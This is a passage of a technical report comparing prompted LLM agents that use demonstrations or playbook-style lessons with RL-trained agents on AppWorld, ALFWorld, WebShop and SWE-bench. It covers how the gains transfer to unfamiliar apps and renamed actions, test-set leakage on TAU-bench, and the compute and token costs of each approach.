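The strongest prompted agents in the table use written lessons, while Gupta and colleagues used demonstrations. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tested both on DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Their method, ACE, collects lessons in a "playbook" that goes into the prompt:

1. The model attempts a practice task with the current playbook.
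2. The same model, with a different prompt, reviews the attempt. It reads the test results and AppWorld's reference solution, and works out what went wrong.
3. In a third role, it writes down any lessons that the playbook lacks. Ordinary code adds them to the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

ACE goes through the practice tasks up to five times, and the playbook then stays fixed for the test.

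| Prompt for DeepSeek-V3.1 | Test-N TGC | Test-N SGC |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld's standard ReAct prompt | 63.7 | 42.9 |
| Solved examples | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| Instructions written by GEPA | 64.9 | 44.6 |
| Solved examples and a playbook | 76.2 | 64.3 |

Zhang and colleagues' prompts include the lesson that an agent should find relationships in the phone's contacts and never guess them from payment descriptions. Asked how much money had gone to the user's roommates, an agent made the familiar mistake of looking for payments with words like "rent" in their descriptions. It arrived at 79 instead of 1,068.

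A demonstration of a similar task would contain the same lookup among many other steps. The model would have to recognise that this step mattered and applied to other tasks. A lesson states the rule directly and can warn against a mistake, so even a failed attempt can produce one. However, a demonstration shows exactly how the calls fit together, which a short rule may leave out. ACE's playbooks include pieces of code for this reason.

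Adding the playbook to the examples raised TGC by 11.9 points, or 20 tasks, about twice the standard error even after allowing for grouped tasks. Access to the reference solutions and test results explains little of this gain, because TGC still reached 75.0 with a playbook made without them.

Zhang and colleagues did not choose examples for each task, so these results don't show that selected demonstrations have stopped working. They say they gave the model as many practice examples as would fit, though their printed prompt has slots for three. The standard prompt may also have included AppWorld's fixed demonstration. If so, the gain of 0.6 points, equivalent to one task, measures only the effect of adding more unselected examples. GPT-4o likewise gained nothing from a second random demonstration, but it gained a great deal from relevant ones.

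How a system updates its lessons also matters. When Zhang and colleagues had a model rewrite its entire collection of lessons after each task, the text shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122 in one step, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%. ACE avoids this by adding lessons one at a time. Without one-at-a-time updates, it scored 67.3.

GEPA, which had beaten GRPO on two search tasks, scored only 1.2 points above the standard prompt here. Its final instructions include details specific to single practice tasks, such as moving files created in March to a folder called Rome. GEPA's printed prompt also has no slot for solved examples, unlike ACE's, so the comparison between the two is uneven.

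### Do stronger models still benefit?

ASSAY starts with a collection of lessons like ACE's and measures which ones help. Wang and colleagues ran each model on 15 dev tasks under 12 random selections of lessons, with each lesson having a 40% chance of inclusion. The estimated effect of lesson $j$ on task $i$ is the difference between two success rates:

$$C_{j,i} = \text{success rate with lesson } j - \text{success rate without it}$$

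Suppose that the model solves a task in four of the five trials that include a lesson and in three of the seven that don't. The estimated effect is $0.80 - 0.43 = 0.37$. For a new test task $t$, ASSAY takes a weighted average over the eight most similar dev tasks:

$$\hat{C}_j(t) = \sum_i w_i(t)\, C_{j,i}$$

The weights $w_i(t)$ are larger for more similar tasks and add up to one. ASSAY hides a lesson from the agent if its predicted effect is below $-0.10$. One lesson, for instance, is to match names in a note to contacts before requesting money on Venmo. The lesson raised the estimated success rate by 0.50 on a task about shared expenses but lowered it by 0.67 on a task that needed only one app.

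| Model | Plain | With ASSAY | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9 | 77.4 | 15.5 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7 | 75.6 | 8.9 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.1 | 83.3 | 14.2 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6 | 81.0 | 8.4 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.1 | 88.7 | 6.6 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9 | 89.3 | 5.4 | 34% |

(The table leaves out GPT-4o because its plain score comes from an older version of the model than its score with ASSAY.)

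On AppWorld, ASSAY removed about a third of the two strongest models' failures, which is within the range for the other four models. The results are therefore consistent with lessons helping strong models about as much as weaker ones, relative to how many failures each model started with. Wang and colleagues conclude that lessons help less as models improve. The two strongest models did gain the fewest points, but they also had the fewest failures to remove.

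Wang and colleagues also tested lessons on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an online shop. With lessons, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 73.0% and GPT-5.1 at 62.6%. GPT-5.4 rose from 73.9% to 80.9%, although its score without lessons was already the highest of the seven models. A high starting score does not convincingly explain why GPT-5.1 did not improve, since it started below GPT-4.1.

Part of ASSAY's gain comes from five rules that Wang and colleagues added by hand to the lessons the model wrote. The rules cover matters such as logging in, reading every page of a list and finding people through the phone's contacts. For GPT-5.1, they account for 6.0 of the 15.5 points, and hiding lessons task by task added another 7.5.

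The individual estimates are also very noisy. Wang and colleagues report that the effects of over 90% of lessons vary by more than 0.40 between tasks, but with only 12 trials almost any lesson would show that much variation by chance. A better test was to reverse the rule and hide the lessons with the highest predicted effects. This lowered the score by 4.7 points, which suggests the estimates contain some useful information.

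None of these experiments gave Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.4 whole trajectories selected for each task. Strong models can still benefit from knowledge gained on practice tasks, at least without extended reasoning. It is an open question whether demonstrations would provide that knowledge as well as lessons do.

### ALFWorld and WebShop

On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, small trained agents now solve nearly every task. In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to name a subgoal before each action. If the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, the agent's first subgoal is to find the cup. At every later step, it keeps the current subgoal or switches to a new one, such as cleaning the cup.

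HiPER gives these decisions separate advantages during training. A subgoal's advantage depends on what happens while the agent pursues it, and an action's depends on how well it serves the current subgoal. LOOP gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. HiPER's agent can also change its subgoal after an unexpected result, which Gupta and colleagues' planner could not do.

HiPER beat GiGPO, the best earlier method in Peng and colleagues' comparison, by 6.6 points. GiGPO compares single steps as well as entire rollouts. The table sets both beside prompted agents from the experiments described earlier:

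| Agent | Model | Solved examples in the prompt | ALFWorld success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPER | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | none described | 97.4 |
| Self-generated examples, refined | GPT-4o-mini | yes | 93 |
| GiGPO | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | none described | 90.8 |
| Examples from a fixed database | GPT-4o | yes | 88 |
| Examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | yes | 87 |
| Examples from a scripted expert | Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 83.6 |
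| No examples | Qwen2.5-7B | no | 29.9 |

Peng and colleagues describe HiPER's input as a template with the current observation and the previous subgoal, and mention no solved examples. All the prompted agents except the one in the last row depend on examples. GPT-4o-mini with refined examples scored higher than GiGPO and 4.4 points below HiPER, a gap of about six tasks on the usual 134-task test. The ranking is uncertain because the setups differ, but good examples bring a model that was not trained for the task close to the trained agents. With scores this high, ALFWorld no longer separates the best methods well.

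WebShop, where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a request, leaves more room for improvement. HiPER reached 83.3% there, 8.3 points above GiGPO. The prompted WebShop agents in the DICE experiments ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is too old for a useful comparison. These results show that training methods are still improving on WebShop, but not whether a current model prompted with selected examples would do as well.

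### Repairing real software

SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real problems in open-source software by editing the project's code. A solution counts only if it passes the project's own tests. Pu and colleagues applied CANOPY's principles to Qwen3.5-9B and raised its score from 31.3% to 47.9%, averaged over four attempts per task. Allowing more turns and a longer context at test time increased the score to 50.2%.

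*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports scores for prompted Claude models in two harnesses, Terminus-2 and Anthropic's Claude Code:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.7 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.3 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0 | 73.3 |

(Anthropic's own training of these models may have included similar coding tasks.)

Even Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, scored at least seven points higher than the trained Qwen model, and Opus 4.6 scored more than 20 points higher. Newer Claude models have come out since. The exact gaps are uncertain because Pu and colleagues used a third harness, which gives the agent only a command line. On a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, Haiku 4.5 scored 8% in Terminus-2 and 45% in Claude Code, though a fault in one of the setups may partly explain so large a difference.

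CANOPY removed about 24% of the base model's failures on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73% on AppWorld's normal tasks under the original limits. One likely reason is that practice was closer to the test on AppWorld, where the normal tasks use apps the agent has already learned to use in training. For SWE-bench, Pu and colleagues removed every training task that came from a project in the test, so the agent could learn general habits of software repair but had to work out each project's code afresh. A much larger model has more programming knowledge to apply to an unfamiliar project, and training a small model on other projects may not make up the difference.

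## Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar apps and changed interfaces?

Every task in Test-C, AppWorld's challenge set, needs at least one app that neither the demonstrations nor the training tasks cover. On this set, GPT-4o kept about a third of its gain from selected demonstrations, and Qwen2.5-32B kept about three quarters of its gain from LOOP. About nine tenths of the gain from CANOPY, the newer reinforcement learning method in the table, carried over.

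| Agent | Test-N TGC | Gain | Test-C TGC | Gain | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, selected demonstrations | 50.6 → 65.8 | 15.2 | 33.6 → 38.7 | 5.1 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, LOOP | 39.2 → 71.3 | 32.1 | 21.0 → 45.7 | 24.7 | 77% |
| Qwen3-14B, CANOPY | 32.4 → 83.2 | 50.8 | 19.7 → 66.1 | 46.4 | 91% |

(GPT-4o starts from its score with one fixed demonstration, and the other two agents start from their base models' scores. CANOPY's scores, before and after training, are for runs of up to 100 turns.)

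The methods rank in the same order when the gains are measured in other ways. Demonstrations removed 31% of GPT-4o's failures on Test-N and 8% on Test-C. LOOP removed 53% and 31% of Qwen's, and CANOPY removed 75% and 58%. On SGC, GPT-4o kept 29% of its Test-N gain on Test-C, and LOOP kept 55%.

### How firm are these shares?

GPT-4o's share is a ratio of two noisy gains. If $G_N$ and $G_C$ are the gains on the two test sets, the standard error of the share is roughly

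$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{G_C}{G_N}\sqrt{\left(\frac{\text{SE}_C}{G_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{SE}_N}{G_N}\right)^2}$$

The share of the Test-N gain that carries over to Test-C is 34% for GPT-4o and 77% for LOOP, with standard errors of about 26 and 17 percentage points. These assume standard errors of about 5.4 points for a gain on Test-N and 3.5 on Test-C, which allow for tasks that come in groups of three. The two shares therefore differ by only about 1.4 standard errors. GPT-4o's share also depends on the baseline, and would be exactly half if measured from its scores in the original AppWorld paper (48.8 on Test-N and 30.2 on Test-C).

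The other agents that Chen and colleagues trained make a fluke less likely. Apart from the one that imitated reference solutions and got worse, they kept between 47% (PPO) and 110% (GRPO without the KL penalty) of their Test-N gain on Test-C, and most kept between 61% and 98%. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which only imitates the base model's own successes, kept 62%, so an agent can keep most of its gain without reinforcement learning.

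But these agents all started from the same model, Qwen, which solved 21.0% of Test-C before training. GPT-4o solved 33.6% before it was given selected demonstrations. If it was already better at navigating unfamiliar apps, the demonstrations may mostly have added knowledge of particular apps, which is the kind least likely to carry over. GPT-4o's low share would then reflect the model as much as the method.

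Test-C tasks are also harder, so an agent can fail them for reasons unrelated to the new apps. The limits on a run matter too. Raising CANOPY's limit from 50 turns to 100 and giving it a longer context increased the trained agent's score by 3.7 points on Test-N and by 11.5 on Test-C, from 54.6 to 66.1. Pu and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly on the hardest tasks and the unfamiliar apps. If the smaller limits lowered the base model's Test-C score in the same proportion as its Test-N score, CANOPY would have kept about 72% of its gain on Test-C under those limits, close to LOOP's share. GPT-4o was also limited to 50 steps.

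### What might carry over, and how to find out

One plausible explanation is that the two methods teach different things. A demonstration supplies particular API calls. AppWorld's 457 functions have 1,470 parameters, and a solved Venmo task shows exactly which ones a payment request needs, but it contains nothing about the functions of apps it doesn't use. Challenge tasks involve two apps on average, so a demonstration can still help with the familiar part, and with steps that work the same way in every app, such as fetching a password. That would explain why Gupta and colleagues saw some improvement on Test-C even though none of their examples used the new apps.

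Reinforcement learning can strengthen habits that work in any app. For example, LOOP trained Qwen to read documentation and make fewer assumptions, which should help it use unfamiliar functions.

This is a hypothesis, because Chen and colleagues counted these habits on practice tasks, not on Test-C, and neither group sorted its Test-C failures by whether a call to an unfamiliar app caused them. The guidelines that Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-4o also included the most important habit, reading documentation first.

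Three experiments would test the explanation:

1. Give Qwen2.5-32B selected demonstrations and run it on both test sets. If it also keeps only about a third of its gain, the method is the likelier cause. If it keeps three quarters, the model is.
2. Add solved tasks that use the missing apps to GPT-4o's pool, taking them from scenarios outside the test. If missing API calls are the problem, the gain on Test-C should rise towards 15 points.
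3. Rename the functions of the familiar apps and update their documentation, but leave the old demonstrations in the prompt. An agent that relies on reading documentation should lose little, while one that copies calls should lose much of its gain.

### When familiar actions get new names

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment similar to the third one, but on other benchmarks. It tests whether fine-tuned agents understand their tools or have memorised how to call them. The method, PIPE, renames the available actions and keeps everything else the same, including the tasks and the action descriptions. One version uses synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and the other uses meaningless symbols. An agent that reads the descriptions should do about as well as before.

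They applied PIPE to 16 environments from two collections, AgentBench and AgentGym. For AgentGym, they fine-tuned four models on recorded trajectories and tested each one before and after. These are the results for Qwen3-14B in three environments, including SciWorld, which simulates science experiments:

| Environment | Agent | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Untrained | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
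| WebShop | Fine-tuned | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
| SciWorld | Untrained | 54.6 | 51.2 | 50.3 |
| SciWorld | Fine-tuned | 81.2 | 65.5 | 54.5 |
| ALFWorld | Untrained | 50.5 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| ALFWorld | Fine-tuned | 55.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |

The untrained model's scores barely changed, except for a small drop on ALFWorld with symbols, so the new names did not make the tasks much harder. Averaged over the two kinds of renaming, the fine-tuned model kept 93% of its gain on WebShop and 35% on SciWorld, but on ALFWorld it did worse than before training. The other three fine-tuned models kept 85% to 91% of their gains on WebShop and 30% to 46% on SciWorld. On ALFWorld, two of them fell below their untrained versions and the third stayed 1.5 points ahead.

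In one ALFWorld transcript, the action "go to" had been renamed "navigate to". When the agent wrote "go to desk 1", the environment returned an error message with the instruction to use "navigate to". The agent then repeated the mistake by writing "go to drawer 1".

The AgentBench results are more dramatic but harder to interpret. AgentLM, a family of older Llama 2 models fine-tuned on AgentBench trajectories, nearly stopped working on a renamed WebShop. The middle-sized model's score fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and to 3.1 with symbols. Gu and colleagues compared these agents with OpenAI models, not with Llama 2 without the fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. GPT-5-mini, which had no such training, also scored much lower with symbols, falling from 36.2 to 1.3.

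To measure the dependence directly, Gu and colleagues offered agents both names for every action and counted which one they used. If an agent uses the original names $a_k$ times in task $k$ and the synonyms $b_k$ times, its interface reliance is the geometric mean of a ratio over all $K$ tasks:

$$\text{IR} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k+1}{b_k+1}\right)^{1/K}$$

A score of 1 means no preference between the old and new names. An agent that used the old names eight times and the new ones twice in every task would score 3. On SciWorld, the four models scored between 0.2 and 0.9 before fine-tuning and between 2.7 and 7.7 after it. On ALFWorld, the two AgentLM models in this test scored 15.5 and 9.9. But on WebShop they scored 1.0 and 0.9, so a preference for old names can't be the whole reason for AgentLM's collapse there.

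Gu and colleagues suggest that agents memorise names when they have to learn many actions from limited data. Consistent with this, environments with only a few actions, such as a crafting game and a database task, showed small drops. If they are right, fine-tuning on recorded solutions would be risky in AppWorld, which has 457 functions and 90 training tasks. However, WebShop's results differ so much between the two collections that the models and training data must matter too.

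More training sometimes made the agent less sensitive to renaming. When Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned for eight passes over the AgentBench data, its score on database tasks at first rose with the original names and fell with the new ones. Later the score with the new names recovered and the gap narrowed. On SciWorld the gap persisted throughout training. A developer who picks a checkpoint by its score on the original interface could therefore choose one that handles changed interfaces worse than necessary.

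All of these agents learned by imitating recorded trajectories, so the experiment is only weak evidence about how LOOP or CANOPY would handle renamed functions. Test-C shows that a trained agent can learn new function names from documentation, but it doesn't settle the question either, because the agent has no old names to unlearn. If Venmo renamed its payment function, an agent that had practised the old call thousands of times might keep using it.

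Demonstrations have a similar weakness. Gupta and colleagues advise the agent not to look up functions that an example already shows, which would mislead it after an update. This is easier to fix, though, because a developer can delete the outdated examples and have the agent solve the practice tasks again, whereas the trained agent may need more training.

### Examples from a different kind of task

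Test-C's new apps still resemble the old ones, with the same documentation and Python interpreter. In *Bifrost*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between less similar tasks. They had small Llama models solve one kind of problem, then used the solutions as examples for another. Solved algebra problems served as examples for school mathematics (GSM8K), and solved elementary science questions served as examples for graduate-level ones (GPQA-Diamond).

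Their method, also called Bifrost, adjusts the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it reads. It takes the hidden state $h(\hat q)$ for the new question and subtracts the average over the $k$ old solutions $c_i$. It then adds a multiple of the difference while the model writes its answer:

$$\Delta = h(\hat q) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(c_i), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\Delta$$

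The method aims to steer the model away from what is specific to the old tasks and towards the new one, without changing its weights. The baseline in the table is the same model reasoning step by step without examples.

| Questions | Model size | No examples | Examples in the prompt | Bifrost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1B | 42.2 | 23.8 | 44.7 |
| School mathematics | 3B | 70.2 | 62.5 | 81.4 |
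| School mathematics | 8B | 74.7 | 80.8 | 90.2 |
| Graduate science | 1B | 4.0 | 23.2 | 44.4 |
| Graduate science | 3B | 12.6 | 25.3 | 32.8 |
| Graduate science | 8B | 17.7 | 22.2 | 37.9 |

In mathematics, ordinary examples hurt the two smaller models and helped the largest. In science they seem to have helped all three, but they may have taught the models little more than how to format an answer. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the models scored far below that without examples and close to it with them. Bifrost did better in every row, although, oddly, the smallest model got the highest science score.

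Examples also helped more when they came from a similar task. On a programming test, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 8.7% of problems on the first try without examples. It solved 10.2% when its prompt included solved programming problems from another test, but only 8.8% when the prompt included solved mathematics problems. Bifrost raised the result with mathematics examples to 12.7%.

These results are better evidence for adjusting hidden states than for reusing examples. When Tran and colleagues removed the examples from the prompt but kept the adjustment, the score on school mathematics fell only from 85.0 to 84.3. Using incorrect old solutions raised the score, so the benefit can't depend on copying a correct method.

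None of these tasks involves acting in an environment. Bifrost also needs access to a model's internal states, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-4o. For prompted agents, the practical lesson is to check that examples from a distant task help before using them, especially with a small model.

### Test tasks among the examples

Examples can also seem to carry over when they contain the answers to the test. This happened with TAU-bench (τ-bench), a customer service benchmark. Its official code includes a "few-shot" agent for airline tasks, such as changing a booking, which loads solved examples from a file. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran this agent with several models for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). They then had a language model search the run logs for problems, and it found that the file contained tasks from the test set.

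Kapoor and colleagues excluded the agent from their analysis. They also removed its results from the public leaderboard on December 8, 2025, according to the changelog on *TAU-bench Airline*, the leaderboard's page for these tasks. The valid results on that page come from an agent that calls tools without the leaked file.

Selecting examples by similarity would make such a leak worse. A test task has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, the highest possible, so the search would retrieve its solution whenever the pool contained it. Removing exact copies isn't enough on AppWorld, because another variant of the same scenario would reveal nearly as much of the solution. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by taking all their examples from the train and dev sets, which share no scenarios with the test sets.

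Training on test tasks would also inflate scores. It would be harder to detect afterwards than a leaked demonstration, which anyone with the records can find in the prompt, because a trained agent's weights contain no readable list of its training tasks.

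## What does each approach cost?

Most of the cost of training comes before the agent does its first task, while demonstrations add a cost to every task. At current rental prices, Chen and colleagues' best LOOP run would cost about $2,300. The same amount would pay for adding a second demonstration to the prompt of GPT-6.2 Sol, a current OpenAI model, on about 11,000 tasks, or about 78,000 if OpenAI's servers reuse the repeated text.

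### One-time costs

The best LOOP run took 42 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 AI processors (GPUs), or 672 GPU-hours. Eight of the GPUs generated rollouts and the other eight updated the model.

*H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) puts the price of renting an H100 at $2 to $12 an hour, with a median of $3.39. Narahari writes for Akash, a marketplace for renting GPUs, but takes the median from a tracker of 53 providers. The LOOP run would cost $1,344 at $2 an hour, $2,278 at the median and about $8,300 at the highest price. Longer contracts are cheaper, though SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price on one-year contracts rose from $1.70 to $2.35 between October 2025 and March 2026.

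One run may not be enough, since LOOP's best run scored about five points above its three-run average. Three runs as long as the best one would cost about $6,800 at the median price. That excludes the search for good settings and any failed runs, and several of Chen and colleagues' runs diverged.

Most of the training time probably goes into generating rollouts. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) reports that in a GRPO run on mathematics, generation took 72.9% of the time and updating the model took 12.7%. The number of rollouts is therefore a rough guide to how many GPU-hours training takes. CANOPY used about twelve times as many rollouts as LOOP, which would take about 8,000 GPU-hours at LOOP's rate. However, CANOPY's model is less than half the size of LOOP's and should need less time per rollout.

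The method in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* samples one rollout per task, while its GRPO baseline samples eight. GRPO took 1.21 to 2.30 times as long for the same number of training steps, with the largest difference on ALFWorld. The two methods may not produce equally good agents after the same number of steps, so the time saved in reaching a given accuracy could be smaller or larger.

Other training runs have needed far more compute than LOOP. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a replication of ReTool, a reinforcement learning method for mathematics, on the same Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct model. The replication took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at the paper's assumed rate of $0.50 an hour. That rate suggests cheaper GPUs than H100s, so the hours are not directly comparable with LOOP's.

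Making demonstrations costs much less. Sarukkai and colleagues paid about $0.59 per task to run Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AppWorld, so their 147 practice tasks cost about $87. Gupta and colleagues don't give a price for their annotation, but their token counts allow an estimate. A second trajectory adds about 100,000 tokens to a task and raises its cost by 40%. An attempt with one trajectory, as in their annotation, should therefore use about 250,000 tokens. At $2.50 per million tokens, one attempt at each of the 147 tasks would cost about $92, plus the model's output and the retries.

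### Why repeated text can be cheap

The 100,000 extra tokens are mostly repetition, because the agent's prompt includes both selected trajectories at each of its roughly 12 steps. A single trajectory must therefore be about 8,000 tokens long.

Prefix caching reduces the computation this repetition requires. What a language model computes for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a server can store these results and reuse them for the next request, as long as the new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. The server has to recompute everything from the first token that differs.

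An agent's prompt suits caching well because each step normally adds text only at the end. A demonstration at the start stays the same for the whole run, so the server processes it once and then reads it from the cache. A fixed demonstration can also stay in the cache from one task to the next. Selected demonstrations usually change with the task, so the server has to process them in full once for each new task.

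That discount doesn't apply to snippets, because they change at every step and the server has to process each one afresh. Since they come at the end of the prompt, the cache for the earlier text stays intact. If they came before the record of the run, the server would have to process that whole record again at every step.

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, charges $2.00 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol and $0.10 for cached ones. Storing text in the cache for 30 minutes costs $2.50 per million. Suppose that snippets add 1,000 tokens at each of 12 steps:

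| Addition to the prompt | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| One trajectory of 8,000 tokens | $0.200 | $0.029 |
| Snippets of 1,000 tokens per step | $0.024 | $0.024 |

Gupta and colleagues found that snippets added very little to the cost of a task. In this report's estimate, a snippet costs about an eighth as much as a trajectory without caching. Caching removes most of that advantage, and the same applies to methods that choose new examples at every step, such as DICE. The snippet length used in the estimate is invented, but caching would shrink the advantage whatever the length.

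### How many tasks pay for a training run?

Let $G$ be the GPU-hours for training, $g$ the price of one, $T$ the tokens that a demonstration adds to each task, and $p$ the price of a token. Training costs the same as the extra demonstration after

$$N = \frac{G\,g}{T\,p}$$

tasks. With $G = 672$, $g = \$2$, $T = 100{,}000$ and $p = \$2.50$ per million, this gives $1{,}344 / 0.25$, or about 5,400 tasks. The other rows use different prices:

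| Prices | Cost of the demonstration per task | Tasks for the price of one LOOP run |
|---|---|---|
| $2 per GPU-hour, $2.50 per million tokens | $0.25 | 5,400 |
| The same, with all its tokens cached at a tenth of the price | $0.025 | 54,000 |
| $3.39 per GPU-hour, GPT-6.2 Sol without caching | $0.20 | 11,400 |
| $3.39 per GPU-hour, GPT-6.2 Sol with caching | $0.029 | 78,000 |
| $3.39 per GPU-hour, GPT-6.2 Astra without caching | $0.80 | 2,800 |
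| $3.39 per GPU-hour, GPT-6.2 Astra with caching | $0.117 | 19,500 |

(GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's more expensive model, at $8.00 per million input tokens. The last four rows assume that newer models would take as many steps as GPT-4o and use as many tokens for the same text.)

The cache discount changes the answer about sevenfold for the two current models, which is more than most disputed differences in GPU price would change it. The calculation covers only the cost of one extra demonstration for the prompted agent. It excludes the large model's other tokens and the costs of running the trained model and retraining it when the apps change.

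A fuller comparison needs the entire cost of a task. For the trained agent, Chen and colleagues' own run gives a rough figure. Eight GPUs produced about 21,600 rollouts in 42 hours, or one for every 56 seconds of GPU time, which costs about $0.05 at the median price. Real use would cost more than this whenever the GPUs were waiting for work. The prompted agents' costs come from Sarukkai and colleagues:

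| Agent | Cost per task | Test-N solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $0.589 | 83% | $0.71 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with Claude's examples | $0.089 | 55% | $0.16 |
| The same, with Claude taking over some steps | about $0.17 | about 66% | $0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after LOOP, on busy GPUs | about $0.05 | 71% | $0.07 |

In the third row, GPT-4.1-mini generates three actions at each step. If they are equivalent, the agent carries one out. Otherwise, it calls Claude. Using Claude throughout costs 3.5 times as much, so the savings cover the $87 spent collecting Claude's examples after about 200 tasks. On ALFWorld, the same combination solved 96% of tasks at $0.024 each, while Claude alone solved 89% at $0.059 each.

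If $F$ stands for one-time costs and $c$ for the cost per task, training becomes cheaper than prompting after

$$N = \frac{F_{\text{trained}} - F_{\text{prompted}}}{c_{\text{prompted}} - c_{\text{trained}}}$$

tasks. Against Claude, that is about 4,200 tasks. Against GPT-4.1-mini with examples, it is about 60,000, and this second figure is fragile. The two agents' costs per task differ by less than four cents, so if running the trained model cost $0.09 instead of $0.05, training would never pay for itself. The LOOP agent would still solve more tasks, and Claude would solve more than either. If a failed task costs the user more than a few cents, as a wrong payment would, those differences in success matter more than the differences in price.

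Running the trained model can also cost more than training it. Running one GPU for 30 days uses 720 GPU-hours, more than the whole LOOP training run. At the median price, that costs about $2,400, enough to run Claude on roughly 4,100 AppWorld tasks. A developer with fewer monthly tasks would save money with Claude even if training were free, unless the GPU can be switched off between tasks. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* makes the same argument for paying per token when demand is low or unpredictable.

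Prompting also has an advantage when the apps change. If updates require retraining every month, the $2,278 training cost has to be recovered within that month, while a new set of demonstrations costs about $90.

### When extra text pays for itself

A demonstration can recover some of its cost by shortening the run, though a second one saved GPT-4o far fewer steps than the first. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, studied this trade-off in software repair, with more than 20,000 runs of seven open models. They calculated the cost of a run as

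$$\text{cost} = U + c\,C + p\,O$$

where $U$ is the number of uncached input tokens, $C$ the number of cached ones and $O$ the number of output tokens. The prices $c$ and $p$ are relative to an uncached input token. They set $p$ to 4 and compared a tenth-price cache ($c = 0.1$) with no discount ($c = 1$).

In one set of experiments, up to 1,000 lines of relevant code were added to the prompt, then replaced with a short index at the agent's first edit or at turn 8. The agent made 18% to 34% fewer reads and searches, but its runs cost 33% to 42% more, even with cached tokens priced at a tenth of the normal rate, and it didn't fix measurably more problems. Random code of the same length didn't change how much the agent searched, so the reduction depended on the code's relevance. Showing only the three most promising functions, about 1,200 tokens, changed the cost by between −12% and +5%.

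Demonstrations on AppWorld raised the success rate as well as shortening the runs, and a developer may be happy to pay more for an agent that solves more tasks. Still, the result shows that taking fewer steps does not necessarily reduce the bill.

Yang and colleagues also tried deleting old text. Removing $B$ tokens saves their cached price at each of the $R$ remaining requests, but the server must process the $S$ tokens after them again at full price. With the agent's actions unchanged, deletion pays if

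$$R\,c\,B > (1-c)\,S$$

In one example, an agent deletes 1,000 tokens that are followed by 5,000 more. At $c = 0.1$, the deletion lowers the total cost only if more than 45 requests remain, and almost all AppWorld runs are shorter than that.

A common method keeps the ten latest command outputs and hides older ones, so it changes the middle of the prompt at nearly every step. For two Qwen models, it cut costs by 19% and 25% without a cache discount, but raised them by 116% and 87% when cached text cost a tenth of the normal price. Using the formula above to choose when to delete cut the increase to 2% or 3%, but still didn't save money for these models, partly because the agents took extra steps to find information again. Of 33 combinations of method, model and agent software, none was cheaper than leaving the prompt alone across the whole range of current prices.

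Caching can also distort cost experiments. When Yang and colleagues ran several versions of a prompt side by side, some runs reused text that the server had stored for others. This made the added code seem to raise costs by 8%, when it actually raised them by 36%.

These experiments ran models on local servers and applied prices afterwards, leaving out the charge for writing to a cache. The percentages may not hold for AppWorld or OpenAI's models, but the formula applies wherever cached tokens cost less than uncached ones.

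### What the prices leave out

Some developers can't train GPT-4o at any price, because OpenAI doesn't release its weights and has closed its fine-tuning service to new users. They would have to train an open model such as Qwen instead, which may be weaker before training.

Privacy also depends more on the model than on the method. An AppWorld agent handles passwords, messages and payments, and prompting a GPT model sends all of these to OpenAI. A trained Qwen model can run on the developer's own machines, but so can an untrained Qwen model with demonstrations. The demonstrations can also contain personal details from earlier tasks.

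Either approach could respond faster. Demonstrations lengthen the prompt but reduce the number of steps, and a small trained model usually generates text faster than a large one. Gupta and colleagues measured steps and tokens, not seconds. OpenAI also sells faster responses, charging three times its standard rate for its fastest service now and six times from March 2027.

Prompting has a clearer advantage when tasks change often. A developer can add a solved task to the pool and use it on the next request, whereas LOOP's best run took almost two days. Sarukkai and colleagues consider such delays impractical for teams that keep redesigning their agents. But a trained agent doesn't need retraining for every new task, as LOOP's results on unfamiliar apps show. The delay matters more when a better base model comes out. Developers can reuse demonstrations with the new model, as GPT-4o's were reused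 with GPT-4o-mini, but they have to start the training again.

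## Do demonstrations and training add up?

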